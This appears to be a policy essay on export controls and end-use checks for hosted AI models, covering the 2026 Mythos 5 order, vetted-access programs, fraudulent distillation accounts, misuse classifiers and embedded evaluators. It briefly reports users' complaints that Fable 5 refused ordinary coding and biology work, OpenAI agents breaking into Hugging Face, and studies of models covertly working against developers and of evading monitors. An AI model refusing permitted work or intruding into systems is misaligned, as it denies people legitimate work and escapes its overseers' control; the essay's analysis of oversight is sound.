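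According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion also claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and the emergency powers law behind most sanctions, and that the models' output was protected informational material.

Three days later, in a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began to ease the restriction. He wrote that there were now safeguards allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he lifted the license requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, expressly waived the requirement for "deemed exports". Commerce therefore evidently still thought that access to a model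 could be a deemed export.

On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a link to Amazon's board, Anthropic had added safeguards against the risk that Amazon's researchers identified. Fable 5 now blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to an older, less capable model. Some users soon complained that it was also refusing ordinary coding and biology work. Anthropic may have agreed to the changes because the flaw was worth fixing, or only to get the models back.

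When the formal license requirement ended, Mythos 5 did not return to everyone who had used it. In a statement summarized in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the model was cleared for American organizations and that it would coordinate with the government on readmitting others, including partners abroad.

Legion then dropped its suit, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge had ruled on its arguments, so Commerce could use the same theory again. A company that received such a letter would have to decide within hours whether to comply, long before a court could rule on whether the order was lawful.

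### The November rule on rented chips

The next change was the November 2026 rule on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS calls it an extension of existing controls, but the rule departs from the bureau's long-standing advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 act authorizes all of the rule, because BIS had urged Congress to pass the remote access bill, apparently believing it needed new powers. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

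The rule also covers some use of AI models. It applies when a data center's customer trains or provides models for companies in the restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a Singapore firm rents chips in Johor and serves a chatbot to companies in Shanghai, the computing power behind the chatbot can count toward the threshold. The license requirement still applies to the exported chips, so the rule appears not to cover a model that an American company serves from Virginia. It also would not cover the engineer in Penang, because Malaysia is not one of the countries whose companies trigger it.

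BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centers that already supply significant computing power to such companies need a license by mid-February to continue.

### Rules that a provider can apply

The June order failed in practice because Commerce made the right to use the models depend on nationality, and Anthropic did not know its users' nationality. This problem was unrelated to the meaning of "release". An internet address gives a rough location, but it cannot show whether a user in Seattle is Canadian or American. Even that location may be wrong if the user connects through another country.

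The provider may not know that a particular person is using the model. Greenberg Traurig notes that companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, which send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. Anthropic would see a request from the company's account, so to apply the order, the company would have had to know the nationality of each employee behind those requests, including contractors and affiliates, and pass it on.

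Even good checks would make many errors. If a model has 100 million users, 30 million of them foreign nationals, a check that classifies 99 percent of each group correctly would admit 300,000 people whose access required a license and shut out 700,000 who were entitled to use the model. Switching the model off admits nobody by mistake, and it was the only safe way for a company that had just received the letter to comply the same evening.

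Lutnick's letter of 26 June replaced the test with one that Anthropic could apply. Anthropic knew which organizations were its customers, so it could compare their names with the annex, and because the permission extended to their foreign employees, nobody had to check each person's nationality. The November rule on data centers similarly depends on where a customer company and its parent are headquartered. That can take work to trace, but the rule has a threshold, so an operator does not have to investigate every small customer in case one is Chinese.

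A list of approved organizations leaves out everyone the government has not considered. Large companies and federal agencies could expect officials to know of them, but a startup like Legion, with a few developers in Canada, would have had to persuade Commerce to add it. An individual customer would have had little chance of getting on the list.

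## Asking AI customers who they are and what they want the model for

The Commerce Secretary's letter of June 2026 reopened Mythos 5 to organizations that the government already trusted. AI companies also keep lists of trusted customers, and anyone who meets the conditions can apply. OpenAI and Anthropic train or filter their public models to refuse some requests about hacking and dangerous biology. Both relax some of these limits for customers who identify themselves, describe their work and accept extra conditions. Their application works much like an end-user certificate.

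### What customers declare

The closest match is the form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The person applying on behalf of an organization must have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply. The organization must state a research purpose that fits its mission, guarantee that its answers are true and report any material change. A false answer or an unreported change is a material breach of contract. The organization must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse of its access.

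A private arms buyer's government is supposed to stamp the buyer's certificate, but no government countersigns OpenAI's form. OpenAI has good reason to be careful, since a customer who made a pathogen with its help would do the company enormous damage. But it loses revenue when it refuses a paying customer, whereas a licensing officer earns the same salary whether or not a sale goes ahead.

Identity is the easiest item to check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals to have a physical passport, driver's license or similar document ready, and a phone in case they need to take a live selfie. OpenAI checks government documents through the company Persona and considers signs such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. These checks can show that the applicant matches the document, but not who will use the account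 later.

OpenAI makes individual members of its cybersecurity program register a hardware security key, a small device that proves the owner's identity without revealing the secret stored inside. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes such sign-in methods, points out that a credential nobody can copy makes a compromised account harder to resell. But the key does little to stop owners from sharing their accounts, because they can sign in and submit someone else's requests.

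Organizations must give Anthropic their legal name, address and business registration number, which Anthropic can check against a public registry. A match shows that the company exists, much as the ministry in Burkina Faso could have confirmed that certificate 0123/SECU/CAB existed. But an impostor can copy a real company's details from the same registry, so Anthropic tells applicants to use an account with their organization's own email domain if they can. An impostor would find such an account harder to get.

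Ownership is harder to establish because many registries list a company's directors but not whoever ultimately controls it. A registered address and a payment card are better evidence of an applicant's country than an internet address, but a middleman in Singapore can supply all three for a customer in Shanghai.

A provider can check a stated purpose only for plausibility. OpenAI compares the purpose with the institution's mission, which would expose a property company that wanted help with viruses. A vaccine laboratory would pass, whatever its staff intended, just as toothpaste was a believable use for the fluorides that Britain licensed for export to Syria. Evidence of past work helps somewhat. Anthropic asks some applicants for professional certificates or a report of an earlier security test, which makes a false story harder to prepare, but a skilled attacker may have genuine certificates.

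The customer also promises to test only systems that it owns or has permission to test. Neither company can tell from a request alone whether the system's owner has agreed.

Providers can enforce some promises automatically, which an arms exporter cannot do. In Anthropic's developer console, an organization that exceeds the user limit for certain kinds of access loses that access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

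### Vetted access in late 2026

Anthropic's program covers cybersecurity, as does OpenAI's Daybreak. Both have a lower tier for defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software, and a higher tier for people who attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. OpenAI also has two programs for biology, one for its general models and one that gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life sciences research.

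| Program | Who can apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business check, description of the work, multi-factor sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Proof of testing experience, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, review in collaboration with the US government |
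| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | For individuals: age 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, hardware key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Separate approval, stronger verification |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organizations | Verified affiliation, purpose that fits the institution's mission |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Business customers and laboratories at US universities | Organizational check, statement of intended use |

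Suppose a security firm in Penang with six employees wants to use Claude to look for weaknesses in the pump factory's network. It would need Red Team Access, which is for offensive work. If it had no industry accreditation or similar credential, it would have to show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A dishonest firm could meet the first two conditions by buying an old company and building a website, but the other two would be harder to meet.

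Approval would cover only tests of the firm's own systems. To work for the factory, the firm would need a second approval as a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. This resembles an arms certificate that allows re-export only with the exporter's consent. But Anthropic approves the service, not each client, so it may never learn the factory's name. OpenAI lets Daybreak members test systems with the owner's authorization, but forbids them to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders.

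The companies reveal little about how many people they admit. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its cybersecurity program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). These figures are goals, and they do not show how many applicants OpenAI turned away. A provider that refuses 2 percent of applicants is probably running a very different check from one that refuses 40 percent, even if both admit the same number.

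### Limits by country and owner

Some customers cannot get access even if they prove who they are. Citing national security, Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, a blog post by the security-key maker Yubico, reports that OpenAI is tightening its own restrictions on high-risk organizations and countries.

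The US government came close to requiring similar checks from cloud companies, which rent out servers and storage. In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have had to look for the customers' ultimate owners, make sure foreign resellers ran similar checks, and drop resellers that did not. Baker Botts, a law firm, explains that they would also have had to report foreigners who used their servers to train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

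The proposal carried out two presidential orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021, and Joe Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy collected that March. Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule since then.

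Commerce now seeks much of the same information through its November 2026 rule, which relies on chip suppliers to ask data centers about their customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may also need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. Katten advises data centers to obtain statements of use, including any plans to train models, and to include a ban on resale and a right to audit in their contracts. These terms resemble the promises in an arms certificate.

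The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of American cloud companies regardless of what they used the servers for. The November rule has a threshold that exempts most small customers. Neither clearly requires a company that sells access to a hosted model to identify the model's users.

### False accounts and resellers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of getting around its ban. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their own models on the replies. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

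This comes to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Many of the requests were also harmless in themselves. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A customer who declared "data analysis" as the purpose would have been telling the truth. Anthropic recognized the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times. Some of DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods.

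None of the three companies had publicly answered Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed, a trade publication, reported it. Anthropic identified them mainly from its own records, with some corroboration from partners it did not name. It has an interest in making the accusation because it competes with all three and campaigns for export controls, but publishing it also meant admitting that thousands of false accounts had passed its checks. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions.

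The false accounts are the equivalent of forged certificates. Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploited its arrangements for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, and that it has tightened verification for all three. Presumably many of them posed as students, researchers or founders. A provider could expose a false student by asking the university, just as Yugoslavia could have exposed the papers for Liberia by asking Nigeria's defense ministry. The exploitation of security research programs is worrying because applicants to those programs already had to explain why they needed access.

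Resellers are more like the officials who signed genuine certificates for weapons they knew would go elsewhere. Commercial proxy services open accounts and sell the access to customers that Anthropic would refuse. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Better identity checks would make this business more expensive to run because it depended on false accounts.

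These checks would be much less effective against a reseller that used a real company with a real director. A company like the buyer described in the Super Micro indictment could open an AI account with authentic papers, and its only lie would be the promise not to share access. To catch this, the provider would have to notice that a small trading firm was sending far more requests than its staff could need.

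A customer can also apply honestly and break its promise later, as the buyer of the Swiss grenades may have done. It may lend out its account, start a different project or be sold. OpenAI requires biology customers to report such changes, but a customer that breaks its original promise may well fail to report them. A provider can recheck ownership every year without relying on the customer to report a sale. For a similar reason, the State Department visits foreign defense companies that have changed hands.

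Anthropic's records were useful even where its checks on new accounts failed. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details from Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A supplier of chemical precursors could rarely learn so much while deliveries were still under way.

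### Who bears the cost

The clearest drawback of these checks is that they exclude some legitimate users. Individuals cannot apply for the higher cybersecurity tiers at either company, so a skilled independent researcher has to join an organization or accept more refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan open only to university laboratories in the United States. A biologist in Nairobi would need an institution with a business agreement, which a poorly funded laboratory is less likely to have.

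Customers also give up privacy. Anthropic requires most members of its program to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. A security tester's requests may describe exactly how to break into a client's network, so the stored data could be valuable to a thief. Anthropic exempts some organizations and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. Individuals hand over identity documents and possibly a picture of their face, which, unlike a password, they cannot change after a leak.

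The checks can delay and inconvenience customers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. A security team in the middle of an attack could not wait that long. OpenAI warns individual members that they may be unable to recover an account if they lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys.

Supporters can answer that checks increase legitimate use if the alternative is to refuse everyone. Without a vetted program, a provider would have to block the firm in Penang along with anonymous attackers. Applying is also voluntary, and ordinary customers keep the normal service without showing a passport.

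OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that the additional information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but meaningfully reduces the risk when combined with other safeguards. Neither company has published evidence of how much its checks reduce the risk. Measuring this would require testing the checks, for example by hiring people to apply under false identities and counting how many get through.

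The size of the group matters as much as the quality of the check. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 20 of them intend harm. If the provider catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 3 percent of the others, it would turn away about 300 honest applicants, who could appeal or send more evidence. The same check on 100 million ordinary users would wrongly reject about three million people, most of whom would have wanted help with something like a letter or a spreadsheet.

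### The capability at which checks begin

For this reason, the companies apply their strictest checks to particular abilities and leave the rest of the service open. Anthropic tells customers they do not need its program for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, but may need it to confirm that an attacker could exploit a flaw or to carry out an authorized attack.

OpenAI also raises its access requirements as its models change. Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red members get fewer refusals from the later GPT-6.2 Sol. The specialized GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red. The company can therefore demand more evidence for a new model without making existing customers reapply to use an old one.

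The case for asking customers to identify themselves weakens when other models catch up. OpenAI predicts in its cybersecurity plan that the most advanced abilities will not stay with a few American companies for long. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, an attacker can download it without identifying himself, and the checks on the hosted model fall mainly on honest customers. Providers could then stop asking for identification for that kind of work, but they would first need to decide which abilities they still wanted to keep from attackers. GAO found that officials had not taken the equivalent step when they raised the limits on exported computers.

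## What a check on use could look like for an AI model

Once a provider has accepted a customer, it can monitor the customer's use of the model every day, whereas the Commerce Department can at best send an officer for an afternoon. A provider could still follow the five steps of a Commerce check. Suppose the pump maker in Penang pays for a hosted model, and its engineers use it to check calculations.

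### The five steps with a hosted model

The first step is targeting. Commerce's specialists search shipping records largely by hand, and officers then check less than 1 percent of exported items. The provider can run a classifier, a program trained to recognize suspicious text, on every request. If an engineer in Penang asks how to balance a rotor that turns 60,000 times a minute, the classifier can flag the question within seconds, because uranium centrifuges spin about that fast, far faster than irrigation pumps. The provider can also record the reason for each flag, which Commerce's specialists failed to do. But makers of vacuum pumps need fast rotors too, so the classifier will also flag honest engineers.

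An AI provider can check how a customer uses its model with almost no scheduling. It needs no appointment and no approval from a host government such as Malaysia's. The customer agreed to monitoring when it accepted the terms of service, and it gets no warning that would let it stage a site for inspection. But the provider does not visit the factory. An officer inspecting a milling machine might notice that the workshop is far too small for its orders, while the provider sees only what the engineers type.

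In the third step, inspection, the provider can read the engineer's question and the model's reply. This is much better evidence of use than finding a machine in the right place, but it still may not show the purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps whose operators had Claude write about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, posing as people. The operators' instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Nobody could have seen the fraud in a single exchange, because it depended on the apps hiding the AI from users and charging them to keep talking.

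The provider may also not know whose request it is reading. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of secretly passing almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One of those customers, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analyzing surveillance footage of a particular person. That customer could not have declared an end use to Anthropic because they did not know Anthropic was involved.

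The provider has a clear advantage in documentation because its computers record requests automatically, while Commerce's files often lacked supporting records. But complete logs are a risk to customers, whose requests may contain trade secrets, so providers usually limit how long they keep them. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to monitor Fable 5. If investigators found an illicit centrifuge two years later and asked who had helped with the rotor, the log would have been deleted, though a bill of lading might still be on file.

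The last step is reporting and follow-up. The provider can close an account at once, while Commerce can be slow to restrict a suspicious buyer, and diverted goods have to be found and brought back. But closing the account does not remove the rotor calculation from the engineer's laptop, and it may not keep the customer out. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

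Sometimes the provider can't close an account without hurting a victim. In one case, hackers stole a company's API key (the password its software used to reach the model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Any check of the account's owner would have found a real company with an honest purpose.

### False alarms among a billion accounts

Misuse may be so rare that most of the accounts a classifier flags belong to honest people. Nobody has published a reliable rate of misuse, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose a provider has a billion accounts, and one in 100,000 belongs to a misuser. Its classifier flags 99 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

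| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Honest customers | 999,990 | 998,990,010 | 999,990,000 |
| All accounts | 1,009,890 | 998,990,110 | 1,000,000,000 |

The classifier misses only 100 misusers, but about one in 102 flagged accounts belongs to a misuser. A provider that closed every flagged account would shut out a million honest customers to stop 9,900 misusers. The share of accounts flagged, 0.1 percent, also overstates the true rate of misuse by a factor of about 100. The prevalence formula corrects this error when someone has measured the classifier's accuracy.

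Improving detection would hardly help, because even a perfect detection rate would add only 100 misusers to the list of flagged accounts. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would remove 900,000 honest customers from the list, but only 9 percent of the accounts still flagged would belong to misusers.

The provider could have people review the flags. At ten minutes each, the million flags would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for 84 reviewers. A large company could afford that if the flags accumulated over a year, but if a new million arrived every week, it would need about 4,400 reviewers. A second classifier could shorten the list, but it would help much less if it reacted to the same signs as the first. Both would probably flag the vacuum pump maker's questions.

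The response can also depend on how sure the provider is. A refused answer delays an honest engineer by only a few minutes, so a provider can let the classifier refuse on weak evidence. Closing the factory's account could stop its work for days, so a person should look at the requests first.

Random checks could help Commerce detect widespread diversion, but they would be of little use for an AI model. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a misuser, a provider would have to review about 300,000 random accounts for a 95 percent chance of finding even one, assuming that reviewers recognized every misuser they saw. The provider could test the classifier more cheaply by hiring 200 testers to work through realistic forbidden projects on ordinary accounts and counting how many the classifier caught. If it caught 150, the detection rate for that kind of project would be about 75 percent, give or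 take 6 points. The test would not cover methods of misuse that the testers hadn't thought of.

### What providers have published

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It had banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half.

This growth does not show that misuse rose sixteenfold in a year. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban, so the totals include people who may have broken no other rule. Resellers also open thousands of accounts at a time. The company may also have changed what it counts. Its 2025 edition attributed the figure to violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 edition also mentions its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

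Customers appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is more than one appeal in ten and about 0.4 percent of all bans. The share of bans that were mistaken is probably higher than 0.4 percent, since many honest customers would open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

The company's figures for one kind of misuse are easier to interpret. In the same six months, it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, and 84 percent of them came from matching uploaded files against known ones. The software computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and checks it against a list, much like comparing a serial number with an invoice. No such list exists for requests about rotors or network flaws, where an honest request and a harmful one can use the same words.

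For hacking, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of their owners used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and 54 used it to move deeper into networks they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33 percent of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 percent in the second.

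The company counted only the 832 cases it could study in detail and left out others it had banned for hacking. The rise in risk could therefore come from attackers becoming more dangerous, or from investigators getting better at documenting dangerous ones. Dividing 832 by the number of customers would not give the rate of misuse.

OpenAI publishes mostly case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its June report, described ten, including deceptive job schemes and influence campaigns. In October 2026 it announced bans on two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russian group ran a front research center in Latin America and mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see the group use its models to make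 the propaganda. It learned about the campaign because the operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, and a more careful team would have written them elsewhere.

Case studies have the same selection problem as Commerce's ratings. Anthropic calls its cases the most notable and novel it has found and warns that they are not typical. Neither company says how many suspicious accounts its staff reviewed and cleared, and they cannot count the misusers they never noticed. Both also have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant.

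One provider's records also cover only part of an operation. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly finding people who combined several companies' models. The operators of the dating apps used Claude for conversation, another model to suggest replies and a third to make pictures. Each provider could have judged the use of its own model harmless. Anthropic passed what it knew to the others, much as members of the Australia Group do after refusing a license. However, the providers have no equivalent of the group's no-undercut rule.

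### Models that run on private machines

A provider can do none of this for an open-weight model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, no company receives their requests or can close their account. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The same would be true of a stolen copy of a closed model, except that the thief would have to hide it.

Some misusers already combine hosted models with models they run locally. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), which covers OpenAI's February report, describes an operation linked to Chinese law enforcement that used hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operators used ChatGPT along with locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the operators kept asking it to polish status reports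 about the campaign. OpenAI could read those reports, but it had no records of what the operators had asked the local models to do.

A distilled model is partway between a hosted model and a stolen one. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 in the campaign it attributes to Alibaba, and claims Alibaba used them to help train its Qwen models. Alibaba would not have needed Claude's weights for this. In its experiments, Anthropic found that such training can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards, even when the exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and outsiders would need to repeat the experiments to settle how much ability is passed on.

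If a copy of a model runs on private machines, an inspector could examine only the hardware. Chips that reported their location would show where a model might be running but not what it was being used for. Hardware checks are also better suited to training a large model, which takes thousands of chips, than to using one. A single server with eight chips can run many open-weight models, and it falls far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule on data centers. An inspector would have to search the server's disks, with the owner's consent or a warrant, to learn what the owner was doing with it, and the owner could have deleted everything beforehand.

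Governments and developers therefore have to do their checking before release, like a licensing office that cannot visit the buyer later. A developer can test what the model enables and decide whether to publish the weights, but it cannot take them back if the tests missed something. Refusing to publish also has drawbacks. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers keeps its patients' records away from any provider, and many researchers need the weights to study how a model works.

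### Who checks the provider

A provider that monitors its own customers acts as both exporter and inspector. It loses revenue when it closes a large account, and outsiders know only what it chooses to publish. The Commerce Department, by contrast, has an Inspector General, who could read its files and report which were missing even if the department objected.

AI companies promised something similar to end-use checks in September 2026. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company with access to its systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary,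 and the companies choose who evaluates them.

Anthropic went first, working with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Two other evaluators have much less freedom so far. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

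Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Six people can still find serious problems in the areas they reach. But the absence of reported problems elsewhere would be little evidence that none exist, just as a few dozen clean visits do little to rule out a low rate of diversion.

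A more basic limit on monitoring use is that METR is not allowed to see customers' data. It can ask how Anthropic's classifiers work and read internal reports about them, but it can't open a sample of accounts and judge whether the company flagged the right ones. That restriction protects the law firms and hospitals whose documents are in the logs. Planted accounts would avoid the problem, since METR's own testers would write every request.

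On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company links the assessments to its commitments under the accord. In a blog post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge. He also doubted that Goodfire's project counted as outside oversight, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

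OpenAI keeps considerable control under its terms with Apollo. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would at least know where evidence was missing.

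In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but if evaluators found that the company had ignored its own rules, a delay would mainly protect the company.

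In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers got a total of six days on site to investigate. There was so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Anyone auditing a billion accounts would have to rely on similar tools, perhaps supplied by the company under audit.

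METR, which has worked on methods for such audits, proposed in October 2026 that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies the same questions. It also wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about what a company withheld. OpenAI has conceded that METR's first assessment there will be narrower than this proposal. Companies object that wide access could leak trade secrets, but a person who had dealt with the laboratories told Reuters that the same information can be relevant to judging a model's risks. METR also stress-tested the monitors that watch for misbehavior by OpenAI's own models, and has a preliminary agreement to assess them again. If METR ran the same kind of test on the monitors that watch customers, it would get the detection rate that providers' threat reports leave out.

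An auditor who doubted that the logs were accurate would need a stricter method. Every hour, the provider could give the auditor a hash of its log, which would reveal none of the contents but would expose any later change. The auditor would then pick entries at random, run the same requests on a copy of the declared model and compare the answers. If the provider had falsified 1 percent of the entries, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry.

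The provider could evade this check by leaving requests out of the log, so the auditor would also have to compare the logged traffic with the computing power the provider's chips had used. Models can give slightly different answers to the same request, so the auditor would have to tolerate small mismatches, and a provider could cheat undetected within that margin. Customers might object to a stranger reading the sampled entries. If the auditor overcame all these problems, they would know what the engineer in Penang had asked and what the model had answered. They would still have to send someone to the factory to find out whether she had built the rotor.
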